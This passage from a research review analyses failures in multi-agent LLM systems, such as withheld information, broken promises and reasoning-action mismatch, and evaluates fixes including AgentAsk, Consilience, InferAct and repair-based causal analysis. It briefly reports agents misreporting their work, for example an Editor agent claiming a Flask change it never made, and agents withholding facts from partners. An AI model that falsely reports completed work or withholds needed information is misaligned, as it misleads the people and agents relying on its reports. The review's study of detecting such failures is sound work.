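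Missing code in a merged program doesn't always mean that an agent broke a promise. In another Outlines run, one agent rewrote a class and overwrote the region where its partner had added functions. The software reported no conflicts, but the functions were gone. Checking whether an agent kept its promise therefore requires looking at that agent's own copy from before the merge.

Successful pairs more often made specific promises. One agent said it would edit lines 68 to 84 of a file, and its partner replied that it would leave those lines alone and insert its own code after line 84. Other agents proposed two complete ways to divide the work and asked their partners to pick one. These observations come from successful runs, so the tasks may simply have been easier to divide.

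### Results with a newer model

*Relic* (2026), which proposes a way of organising agent teams, compares a single agent with pairs on 47 CooperBench tasks. It uses Claude Opus 4.6, which is newer than the 2025 models GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The single agent completed 26 tasks and an ordinary pair completed 13, so the gap remained with the newer model. A pair organised by Relic's method completed 28, which is too close to 26 to show that it did better than the single agent.

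On a larger set of 469 tasks, the best previously released pair of equals, which could use git (a tool for tracking and merging changes to code), completed 59.1%. This is about twice the best score in the original study, but the scores are not directly comparable, partly because *Relic* excludes tasks it classifies as broken (183 of them, if the full set still had 652). Broken tasks would have lowered the original scores of both single agents and pairs, so they are unlikely to have caused the gap between the two.

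### Knowing the right choice and making another

Researchers who study single agents call a related failure the knowing-doing gap. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) defines it as the case where a model can describe how to solve a problem, or even write the correct algorithm, but can't carry it out correctly.

*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) measures the gap with a repeated choice between options that pay unknown rewards. The model has to compute a score for each option and then choose the highest. The score, called an upper confidence bound, adds a bonus for options that the agent has rarely tried. In its standard form it is

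score = average reward + √(2 ln t / n)

where t is the number of choices so far and n is how often the agent has tried this option. Suppose that after ten choices, option A has paid an average of 0.6 over eight tries and option B 0.5 over two. Their scores are 1.36 and 2.02. An agent that computes both correctly and then picks A knows the right choice, by the rule it was following, and makes another.

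Because the scores appear in the reasoning text, the researchers can compare them with the true values and then check the choice separately. They also distinguish agents that pick the best option they have already tried, since these agents are consistently biased against unfamiliar options. Gemma 2 27B got the quantities approximately right, so arithmetic isn't the main obstacle for every model.

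*PaperGuide* (2026), which trains small models to read research papers, uses the same test with three options and 3,200 decisions. Qwen2.5-7B reasoned correctly in 13.7% of the decisions, and it chose the correct option in 41.6% of those. Choosing at random would have been correct 33% of the time, so correct reasoning helped little.

The specially trained model reasoned correctly in 16.5% of decisions and acted on that reasoning in 50.3% of those cases. *PaperGuide* interprets this as a smaller knowing-doing gap. Training made correct reasoning more frequent, but the share of all decisions in which the model knew the right option and chose another went from 8.0% to 8.2%. In both models, wrong reasoning was far more common than failing to follow right reasoning.

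*Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) found a different balance of errors in strong models. It asks models factual questions whose answers together determine the correct next action. For every strong system it tested, including a reasoning model, most errors were wrong actions chosen despite correct answers to those questions. The paper attributes these errors to several problems, such as failing to combine facts or being distracted by irrelevant details. In a simulated household, a model called JEV described the situation almost perfectly. Telling it the next sub-goal still raised its score by 16 points, while giving it more facts had no comparable effect.

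An annotator using MAST would not necessarily label such errors as mismatches, because a model can answer every factual question correctly without working out which action follows. Its action then contradicts no stated conclusion. The choice between scored options is a cleaner test because the scores in the reasoning text single out one option.

All these tests used one agent. The closest multi-agent parallel is *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, in which agents were told to maximise the group's revenue, and sharing information neither helped nor harmed the sender. Several widely used models withheld information anyway. They understood the task, and they performed almost perfectly when software did the sharing for them. This shows that the agents could do the rest of the job, but not that they had concluded in their private reasoning that they should share.

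### Possible causes

An agent's reasoning text appears to influence its actions without fully explaining them. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) took reasoning from one decision in a simple grid world, inserted it into another and made the model act at once. The action followed the inserted reasoning, so the text did influence it. However, changes in what the model believed about its surroundings did not consistently explain changes in which action it preferred. In the earlier *Thought Branches*, edits to the reasoning changed decisions only in some cases.

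An agent may also lose its plan during a long run. This is plausible in CooperBench, where dozens of actions can separate a promise from the code that should fulfil it. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a related weakness, in which models lose track of a value as it changes from step to step. But a lost plan can't explain mismatches in the choice between scored options, because the model computes the scores and chooses in the same response. It also doesn't explain the broken promise about two parameters well, because the agent's final report still listed both. A good test would vary the number of steps between promise and action while keeping the task the same, which CooperBench does not do.

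The agent may also form the right intention but make a badly formed tool call. An editing command might fail or change the wrong lines, and the agent might then report success. This may be what happened when HyperAgent's Editor reported a change to Flask that it had never made. But mismatches also occur when the agent only has to name one of several options, so badly formed tool calls again can't explain all of them.

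A run's log can narrow down the causes of a mismatch. If it contains an edit command that returned an error, the failed tool call is the likely cause. If the agent never issued the command, it either lost the plan or didn't follow it. If the agent's own copy of the code contains the change, the merge removed it. These causes need different remedies, but the label "mismatch" alone doesn't distinguish them.

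### Detecting a mismatch before the action

*Preemptive Detection and Correction of Misaligned Actions in LLM Agents* (2024) presents InferAct, a detector meant to catch an agent's mistakes before it takes actions that are hard to undo, such as a purchase. InferAct uses a language model's ability to reason about beliefs to judge whether the agent's actions fit what the user wants. If they don't, it alerts a person, whose feedback the agent can use to try again. In tests on single agents, InferAct outperformed earlier detectors on three tasks with several models.

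InferAct compares an agent's action with the user's intention, not with the agent's reasoning. It can therefore catch a harmful action that the agent's reasoning supports, which a check for mismatches between reasoning and action would miss. It would presumably not flag an agent that departs from bad reasoning and happens to do the right thing.

The equivalent check between agents would compare an agent's promise with its work before its partner relies on it. For the broken promise about two parameters, a program could have searched the agent's copy for `max_batch_size` when the agent reported that it was finished. This check needs no access to private reasoning and no judgement about the user's wishes, but it works only for promises this specific.

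### Why annotators mark so many mismatches

In MAST's third version, reasoning-action mismatch received about 16 times as many labels as withheld information. One likely reason is that mismatches are easier to see, because the agent's reasoning and its action are both in the record, often next to each other. To find withheld information, the annotator has to know what another agent needed. This explanation is an inference from how the labels work, and Cemri and colleagues did not test it.

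Most of the gap could arise because annotators notice mismatches more easily than withheld facts. If both failures occurred equally often, and annotators caught 80% of mismatches but only 5% of withheld facts, they would record 16 times as many mismatches. But nobody has measured these detection rates, and mismatches may in fact be more common, because an agent can contradict its own reasoning at any step but can withhold a fact only when it has one that a partner lacks.

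CooperBench gives the inference some support. Its judge had to quote the conversation to mark a message as poor. It could quote an unanswered question, but it had nothing to quote when an agent left out a fact that nobody had asked for. Broken promises, which have to be identified by comparing a message with the code, were also rare among the judge's labels but much more common in the runs that people read closely.

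Ignored input fits this explanation less well. It too received few of MAST's labels, even though the record contains both the message and the receiver's later behaviour. The annotator still has to judge how much weight the message deserved, which is harder than spotting a contradiction, so having the evidence in the record isn't enough to identify the failure. Researchers could test the explanation by planting equal numbers of each failure in otherwise sound traces and counting how many of each the annotators find.

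## Tests of fixes

Researchers have raised success rates by reorganising teams, adding a module that asks questions, and steering discussions towards facts that only one agent knows. Most of these trials measured task success, but few measured whether agents withheld less information or asked more questions, so it is usually unclear which failure a fix reduced. The trials also leave open whether the failures come mainly from how people design the systems or from the models they use.

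### Clearer roles and a review loop

Cemri and colleagues tried two kinds of change on two of their systems. In ChatDev, they had seen the chief product officer agent end its discussion with the chief executive agent before they had covered every requirement. The researchers rewrote the role descriptions so that only the senior agent could close a conversation, and told the reviewing agents to look for edge cases specific to the task. In a separate trial, they turned ChatDev's fixed sequence of work into a loop that ended when the chief technology officer agent confirmed that the program satisfied every review, or after a maximum number of rounds.

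Researchers tested two fixes in AG2, where a Student agent and an Assistant agent that can run Python code solve word problems together. The first gave the agents a better-organised prompt with a section on checking the answer. The second replaced them with a Problem Solver, a Coder and a Verifier, and only the Verifier could end the conversation.

| System and tasks | Original | New prompts | New structure |
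|---|---|---|---|
| ChatDev, 32 programs to write | 25.0% | 34.4% | 40.6% |
| ChatDev, HumanEval (short coding problems) | 89.6% | 90.3% | 91.5% |
| AG2 with GPT-4, 200 word problems | 84.75% | 89.75% | 85.50% |
| AG2 with GPT-4o, 200 word problems | 84.25% | 89.00% | 88.83% |

ChatDev solved 8 of the 32 programs before the changes, 11 with the new prompts and 13 with the loop. Even the gain of five could be due to chance (p is about 0.2 if the runs are independent). The AG2 results are more reliable because they come from six repetitions of each test. The new structure helped significantly with GPT-4o but not with GPT-4.

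The new AG2 prompt also adds an instruction to answer "None" if a problem can't be solved because data are missing. The word problems are deliberately altered versions of school exercises. If some of the alterations removed necessary data, this instruction could account for much of the five-point gain by preventing wrong answers, without making the agents any better at asking for the missing data.

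An LLM judge found fewer failures with the new prompts and fewer still with the new structures. In AG2, however, the new prompts raised accuracy at least as much as the new structure with both models, so fewer failure labels evidently don't guarantee more right answers.

Neither change targeted withheld information, ignored input, unasked clarification or mismatch. A plain instruction to ask does not reliably prevent unasked clarifications. The AppWorld agents already had one, but none of them asked why the login failed. The judge also found unasked clarifications in ChatDev, despite its built-in questioning step.

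### A module that asks the questions

Lin and colleagues built AgentAsk, a module that uses a separate small model to ask clarifying questions. It checks every handoff, where one agent passes a message to another. They based it on an audit of 824 logs, in which annotators sorted faulty handoffs into four types. The last two columns of the table come from later tests with AgentAsk.

| Type of error | What is wrong with the message | Share in the audit | Share in the tests | Settled by one question |
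|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data gap | A needed detail, such as a unit or a boundary case, is missing | 29.1% | 36.8% | 82.5% |
| Signal corruption | A fact, figure or format is wrong | 36.8% | 30.9% | 75.4% |
| Referential drift | A name or symbol no longer refers to the same thing for both agents | 27.3% | 20.7% | 58.3% |
| Capability gap | The work has gone to an agent unsuited to it | 6.8% | 11.6% | 49.5% |

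Only the data gap resembles withheld information, though the sender may never have had the missing detail. The module asks a question that the receiving agent should have asked.

At each handoff, AgentAsk works as follows:

1. It reads the user's request, the message, the names of the sender and receiver, and their recent exchange.
2. It decides whether to ask anything.
3. If it asks, it chooses which agent to question and writes one short question.
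4. The answer goes to the receiver, and AgentAsk may ask again about the same handoff.

Training has two stages. The small model first learns to imitate a large model's labels for logged handoffs, which give the error type (or none), the agent to question and the question itself. It can't learn from imitation which questions help, so the second stage uses reinforcement learning. The model gains 1 point for a question that leaves nothing more to clarify at that handoff and loses 1 point if another question is needed. It also receives a penalty for asking often, a bonus for keeping to the required format, and a reward for the success of the whole task, whose weight increases during training.

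Taken alone, the first reward makes asking worthwhile whenever the question is more likely than not to be the last one, whether or not it was needed. A question about a message with nothing wrong with it would presumably also leave nothing to clarify and earn the point. The penalty wouldn't prevent this, because it starts with the second question in a short window. In practice, AgentAsk's low cost suggests that it doesn't ask indiscriminately.

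The researchers added AgentAsk to four existing multi-agent systems whose agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, without changing anything else. The five sets of tasks covered mathematics, general knowledge and short programs. The averages below are calculated from the published figures for three of the four systems.

| Model asking the questions | Gain in accuracy, in points | Added time | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|
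| Llama-3.2-3B, both stages of training | 0.5 | 5% | 5% |
| Qwen-3-4B, imitation only | 0.4 | 5% | 5% |
| Qwen-3-4B, both stages | 3.4 | 9% | 6% |
| GPT-4o-mini, not specially trained | 1.0 | 18% | 16% |
| GPT-5, not specially trained | 4.6 | 31% | 34% |

AgentAsk improved results by 3.3 to 3.5 points, depending on the system, when its trained Qwen model asked the questions. The abstract's figure of up to 4.69% comes from using GPT-5 as the questioner instead. The abstract also puts the added time below 10%. That is true on average, but in 5 of the 15 combinations of system and task set the added time was higher, at up to 19%.

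Nearly all of Qwen's gain came from reinforcement learning, but the same training did little for Llama. AgentAsk's accuracy therefore clearly depends on the model, although Lin and colleagues conclude that its efficiency isn't tied to one model.

They also removed parts of the reward and retrained the model. On one set of programming tasks, accuracy fell from 83.55% to 80.05% without the reward for settling a handoff, 81.34% without the penalty for frequent questions and 81.42% without the format bonus. A model rewarded only for the success of the whole task reached 79.66%, barely above the 79.04% of the system without a questioner, and added 23% to the running time. Rewarding individual questions therefore seems to help. The comparison with PPO, a standard training algorithm, is uninformative because the 20 scores published for PPO are identical to those of the unmodified systems, which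 looks like a copying error. AgentAsk's own training method scored 1.3 to 2.5 points higher on average than a second algorithm, GRPO.

AgentAsk's questions may help partly by revealing corrections. In one example, a student reads a third of a 120-page book on Monday and a quarter of the remainder on Tuesday. An agent took the quarter from the whole book and passed on an answer of 50 unread pages instead of 60. AgentAsk asked whether the quarter referred to the remainder after Monday "rather than the whole book". The agent already had the problem, so the question worked as a hint from a reviewer that had spotted the mistake.

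If many questions are like this, the gain comes from having a second model check the work. That would fit GPT-5's success as a questioner, since GPT-5 is much stronger than the agents it questioned. One control would have the questioner's model solve the tasks alone, and another would have it state its criticism instead of asking a question. If statements helped as much as questions, the checking would explain the gain.

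The questions in these tasks also contained all the necessary information, so AgentAsk has not been tested on a case like the failed login, where one agent holds a fact that another lacks. The column for errors settled by one question comes closest to measuring a failure directly, but it records whether AgentAsk needed to intervene again, not whether a missing fact reached the agent that needed it.

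### Steering a discussion towards unshared facts

Babu and colleagues tested a fix on tasks where the facts are divided among agents. Their system, Consilience, adds a controller that decides after each message what kind of contribution the group needs next and which agent should provide it. The controller can't see the agents' private facts and never answers the task itself.

The controller bases its decision on six numbers. Each agent reports a probability for each option, and the controller averages these and calculates how uncertain the group is and how far individual agents differ from the average. A language model helps to score whether the latest message repeated earlier ones and whether it added a relevant new fact. The fifth number is the length of the conversation.

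The sixth is a warning of premature consensus:

P = p* × (1 − G)

Here p* is the group's average belief in its leading option and G is the score for new evidence, from 0 to 1. The warning applies only if p* is above 0.70, G is below 0.30 and the discussion is still in its early rounds. Otherwise P is zero. In the village evacuation task, suppose the agents give West City a 0.8 chance of being right and the last message scored 0.1 for new evidence. Then P is 0.72, and the controller should question the agreement.

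The simplest version of the controller uses fixed rules:

| State of the discussion | Request | Agent that receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Confident group, little recent evidence | Challenge the leading answer | The one whose beliefs differ most from the average |
| High disagreement | Explain the private evidence behind your view | The same |
| Repetitive or uninformative messages | Give one relevant fact that nobody has shared | The one that has spoken least |
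| None of these | Share facts that distinguish the options | The same |
| Strong, supported agreement after a minimum number of rounds | Stop and vote | All agents |

In other versions, a language model or a small trained network chooses the request. The table below compares two versions with fixed turns on HiddenBench and on travel-planning tasks that Babu and colleagues generated.

| Condition | HiddenBench, 15 models | Travel planning, 12 models |
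|---|---|---|
| Divided facts, no discussion | 8.3% | 25.4% |
| Divided facts, fixed turns | 28.5% | 49.8% |
| Divided facts, rules choose | 84.3% | 65.4% |
| Divided facts, language model chooses and may stop | 81.5% | 66.8% |
| All facts, no discussion | 73.1% | 36.6% |

The improvement on HiddenBench is far larger than those from AgentAsk or the changes to ChatDev and AG2. Parts of the experiment suggest that this improvement came from getting quiet agents to speak. When the researchers removed one type of request at a time, accuracy fell most without the request to the agent that had spoken least. It also fell substantially without the request for new evidence. Removing the request to explain a disagreement made the least difference.

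Consilience even beat agents that had all the facts. Qwen3-4B, for example, scored 82.6% under Consilience's rules and 36.9% when given every fact. Babu and colleagues suggest that receiving evidence in stages helps models combine it. But the agents with all the facts had no discussion, so they also had fewer chances to reconsider. A fairer comparison would give agents all the facts and the same guided discussion.

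HiddenBench may also overstate how well the method works. Its shared facts always point to a wrong answer, so challenging an early consensus is nearly always right there. In ordinary work, an early consensus is often correct, and challenging it could cause harm. The smaller gain on the travel tasks is some reason for caution. Adding tasks whose shared facts favour the right answer would show whether the controller can distinguish a correct consensus from a wrong one.

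Li and colleagues roughly doubled GPT-4.1's accuracy on three tasks by telling agents to share all their information. Babu and colleagues also didn't test this simple alternative. They compare Consilience with fixed turns, so their results don't show how much the controller adds to such an instruction. They report the accuracy of votes and group decisions, but not the share of private facts that agents disclosed.

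The full version of Consilience also checks each proposed request before using it. It tries every available request from the same point in the discussion, lets the agents update their beliefs, and scores each result with a weighted sum of the six numbers. If the proposed request scores worse than the best one by more than a set margin, the controller replaces it. Babu and colleagues set the margin from earlier discussions so that a proposal falls within it with a chosen probability, such as 90%. This guarantee applies only to the discussion's score and doesn't ensure that the final answer is correct.

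With four agents and four possible requests, the check needs at least 20 model calls per round, because each trial requires one message and four updated sets of beliefs. The controller tries to keep conversations short, but its measure of length counts only public messages and so excludes these calls. On the 12 models tested both ways, the rules averaged 83.0% with the check and 82.4% without it, though the two averages appear to cover different numbers of tasks. A developer interested only in accuracy could probably omit the check.

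The exact choice of request may not matter much, since choosing at random among the requests that passed the check still gave high accuracy. A network trained on five HiddenBench tasks averaged 73% on the other 60, compared with 77% for one trained on all the tasks.

### Listing what each agent knows and needs

A simpler approach is to have every agent write down its facts before the discussion starts. Li and colleagues used software to force this disclosure on HiddenBench and eliminated most of GPT-4.1's failures. This is strong evidence that undisclosed facts had caused those failures.

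But each of those agents had only about five short facts. An agent that has read thousands of lines of documentation can't send them all, and its partner might miss the one line that matters in a long list. To choose what to send, the agent needs some idea of what its partner is trying to do. A list of needs avoids this difficulty, since an agent usually knows more about what it lacks than its partner does. The puzzle pairs described earlier did better by asking for rules than by volunteering them, for much the same reason.

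A handoff could combine a short statement of results with a list of open questions. In the AppWorld login, the Supervisor would have had to list "username format" as something it needed, but it might still have failed to do so because it apparently didn't realise the format was the problem. A required list helps most with gaps an agent can recognise before it acts.

### Repairing one error in a failed run

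Repairing a recorded run can give better evidence about causes than comparing success rates. In *EDGE*, Hou, Pitre and colleagues (2026) used repairs to find which failures lead to others. For example, a run may contain five errors, three of which disappear once someone corrects the first.

The method has four steps:

1. Find pairs of failure types, A and B, where A usually comes first and B is more common in runs that contain A.
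2. Remove pairs that other links already explain.
3. In runs where A came before B, have a language model rewrite the step containing A. It uses a repair template for that type of failure.
4. Continue the run from there and check whether B still occurs.

For the first step, Hou and colleagues measure how much A raises the chance of B:

Δ = P(B | A) − P(B | not A)

If B appears in 60% of runs with A and 20% of runs without it, Δ is 0.4. This is only a correlation, since a hard task could cause both failures. The repair is meant to test whether A leads to B. One judge confirms that the repair removed A, and a second looks for B in the continuation. If B disappears in four of ten repaired runs, the estimated effect is also 0.4.

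The researchers built one map of linked failures for MAST from 393 AG2 runs. One link leads from reasoning-action mismatch to premature termination, where agents stop before exchanging the necessary information or meeting their goals. Repairing the mismatch made premature termination less frequent in the continued runs. This is the most direct evidence that one of the four failures leads to another failure.

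Hou and colleagues did not test whether repaired runs succeeded at the task. They leave a full repair loop to future work because it would require rerunning multi-agent systems on a large scale. They held the results of all tool calls at their original values, so that any change came through the agents' reasoning. This is a serious limit for mismatches in particular, because a repaired agent that runs a different command still receives the output of the old one.

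The estimated effects may also be too large. Every run used to test a link already contained B, so B can only stay or disappear when a model continues the run again. It might disappear by chance, and the formula does not subtract how often this happens in replays without the repair. In one part of the study by Huang and colleagues, 42% of the failed runs succeeded when replayed without a repair. A judge that overlooks B in the continuation would also make the repair look more effective.

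Hou and colleagues then used the map to help language models find failures in traces. After a first pass, each model looked again for failures that often follow the ones it had already found. On the MAST runs, this raised GPT-4o's F1 score from 22.9% to 30.0% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 35.0% to 41.6%. Scores also rose on runs that they had not used to build the map.

These detectors are still far too weak to trigger automatic repairs. Averaged across the failure types, only 27% to 32% of their marks agreed with MAST's labels. About 30% of the possible labels were positive, so random marks would have agreed about as often. Types that a model never marked may pull its average down, and MAST's own labels may be wrong, but a system that relied on such a detector would still often repair something that wasn't broken.

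A decisive test for withheld information, ignored input or unasked clarification would repair one such failure in a failed run, let the tools run normally and compare the outcome with a replay without the repair. Neither *EDGE* nor Huang and colleagues did this. The forced disclosure on HiddenBench comes closest, but it covers only withheld information, and only in tasks designed so that agents fail without disclosure.

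### Monitors and training

A runtime monitor checks for problems while the agents are still working. Examples include AgentAsk, InferAct and the early-warning model for debates, but the last two do not directly measure whether an agent withheld information or ignored input.

*Preventing Error Propagation in Multi-Agent AI through Runtime Monitoring* (Sakib and Das, 2026) proposes comparing two agents' reasoning and treating a large difference as a warning sign. Its accuracy figures measure only how answers change when each agent reads the other's reasoning. The agents ran on two small models, Phi-3 14B and Gemma-2 9B, and answered multiple-choice questions.

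Phi-3's accuracy on cybersecurity questions rose from 60.3% to 93.1%. The percentages fit a set of 58 questions, on which Phi-3 corrected 20 of its 23 wrong answers and lost only 1 of its 35 right ones. It made good use of its partner's reasoning and scored above the 87.9% that Gemma-2 had reached alone. Gemma-2 was initially the stronger model on networking questions, and its accuracy there fell from 90.8% to 89.8%, apparently a difference of one question. A strong agent has less to gain from a weaker one, as Gong and colleagues also found with drafted answers.

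A corrected answer doesn't mean an agent had ignored input, since it had received none. A monitor for ignored input would have to check what an agent did with a message after receiving it.

In *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards*, ignored input and unasked clarification became less frequent after training, while the share of conversations marked for withheld information barely changed. Trinh and colleagues trained a model to ask questions, and it resolved more gaps in its instructions and solved more tasks. The evidence that a fix can reduce the failure is therefore strongest for unasked clarification, although their model questioned a simulated person rather than another agent.

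These results are also a reason not to treat training for cooperation as a single remedy. Software can detect when an agent asks a question and reward it for asking. Withholding is harder to penalise, because doing so requires a record of which facts the agent held and which ones its partner needed. Researchers have that information in artificial tasks, but usually lack it for logs of ordinary work.

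### System design or model ability

Cemri and colleagues conjecture that better base models will not be enough to remove the failures in MAST. They compare agent teams to human organisations, where capable people can still fail disastrously if the structure is bad. Their main evidence is that changes to ChatDev's design raised its success rate by up to 15.6 percentage points with the same model. They also found that, when both systems ran on GPT-4o, MetaGPT had 60% to 68% fewer failures than ChatDev in two of MAST's three categories, system design and inter-agent misalignment, but 1.56 times as many in the third, checking the work.

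Cemri and colleagues also doubt that message standards will solve the problem. The Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent standardize the form of messages that agents exchange with tools and with one another, but the failures in MAST occurred between agents that already belonged to the same system and could write to each other in ordinary language. The Phone Agent, for example, could have sent a message about usernames but never did. The researchers attribute such cases to agents' poor sense of what other agents need to know.

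This argument seems right about format, but a standard could still help if it prescribed content, for example by requiring a field for missing information. Cemri and colleagues list standardised communication among their proposed remedies for inter-agent misalignment. They also suggest training models to infer what others need, so their position allows for improvements to the models as well as the systems.

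Their ChatDev trials only weakly support the conjecture. Improvement from a better design doesn't show that a better model wouldn't help, and neither trial targeted the four failures. A stronger test would vary the model and the system separately. The group's 400 runs with open models allow such a comparison, although they weren't collected for it. The table gives failure labels per 100 runs, calculated from the published counts.

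| Model | ChatDev, all failures | MetaGPT, all failures | ChatDev, the four failures | MetaGPT, the four failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 801 | 580 | 153 | 73 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 293 | 213 | 23 | 32 |

Replacing CodeLlama with Qwen reduced the total number of labels by 63% in both systems, while replacing ChatDev with MetaGPT reduced it by about 27% with either model. For the four failures, MetaGPT did better than ChatDev with CodeLlama but slightly worse with Qwen. In these runs, the model mattered more than the system. The comparison is somewhat unfair to system design, because CodeLlama is much weaker than Qwen and the two systems have a similar purpose.

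Other experiments support the view that stronger models lose less when they work together. Sun and colleagues found that the loss from splitting a puzzle between two agents shrank steadily as models improved. But their agents knew that the information was split. On HiddenBench, where agents don't know this, Li and colleagues found no reliable link between a model's ability and its success at pooling facts.

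The Consilience results are probably the best evidence for the design side, because they include a recent and capable model. Groups of DeepSeek-V4-Pro agents scored 43.1% with fixed turns and 100% with the rule-based controller. The model scored 95.4% when it had all the facts, so it could already use them, but the groups lacked a way to bring them out. Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, reached only 37.4% under the same controller and 35.9% with every fact, so better organisation can't make up for a model's inability to use the facts.

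Yan, of Cognition, blames the failures on training that has not required models to communicate with other agents. On this view, a model that is better at programming or mathematics is not necessarily better at sharing information, so models need to be trained specifically to share it. The uneven results of training fit this view better than the idea that greater general ability will remove every failure.

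With a single agent, there is no partner to withhold facts from or ignore, but the agent can still misread a user's request or act against its own reasoning. The evidence for this fix is strong when one agent can do the whole job. In CooperBench, single agents completed nearly twice as many tasks as pairs. A single agent doesn't help when the information is too large for one context, or when some of it belongs to someone who won't share it. Anthropic reports that its team of research agents beat a single agent by a wide margin on the company's own tests, and Cognition argued for single agents but later sold a system with several.

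An experiment could settle more of the dispute by testing a weaker and a stronger model under each of two designs, on tasks where the researchers know which agent holds each fact. They would count undisclosed facts, unasked questions and ignored messages directly, and also measure task success. If the stronger model made these failures rare under both designs, that would support the view that the models are to blame, whereas failures that stayed common until the design changed would support the Berkeley group's view.

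### The trials compared

The effects below come from different tasks and models, so their sizes can't be ranked.

| Fix | Failure targeted | Comparison | Effect | Cost | What the trial measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatDev, clearer roles (Cemri and colleagues) | None of the four | Original prompts, 32 tasks | 8 to 11 tasks solved | Not reported | Task success; judge's failure labels |
| ChatDev, review loop (Cemri and colleagues) | None of the four | Original sequence, 32 tasks | 8 to 13 tasks solved | Extra rounds, amount not reported | Task success; judge's failure labels |
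| AG2, new prompt or structure (Cemri and colleagues) | None of the four | Original pair, 200 problems | 0.75 to 5 points | Not reported | Task success; judge's failure labels |
| AgentAsk with Qwen-3-4B (Lin and colleagues) | Unasked clarification; partly withheld information | Same systems without it | 3.3 to 3.5 points | 3% to 19% more time, 3% to 10% more cost | Task success; whether one question was enough |
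| Consilience with fixed rules (Babu and colleagues) | Withheld information | Fixed turns on HiddenBench | 28.5% to 84.3% | Repeated belief reports; about 20 calls or more per round with the check | Task success |
| Forced disclosure (Li and colleagues) | Withheld information | Ordinary discussion, 18 tasks, GPT-4.1 | 3.7% to 92.6% | Longer first messages | Task success, with disclosure guaranteed |
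| Repair by template (Hou and colleagues) | Mismatch, among others | Original run before the repair | Less premature termination after repairing a mismatch | Continuing each run and judging it twice | Later failures, not task success |
| Exchange of reasoning (Sakib and Das) | None of the four directly | Each model's first answer | From 1 point lower to 33 points higher | One or more extra answers per question | Task success; answers corrected and lost |
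| Training with information rewards (2026) | Withheld information, ignored input, unasked clarification | Same models before training | Withheld information 18.5% to 18.7%; the other two fell | Training | The failures, as marked by a judge |
| Training to ask (Trinh and colleagues) | Unasked clarification | Qwen3-32B before training | More gaps resolved, fewer irrelevant questions, more tasks solved | Training | The failure and task success |
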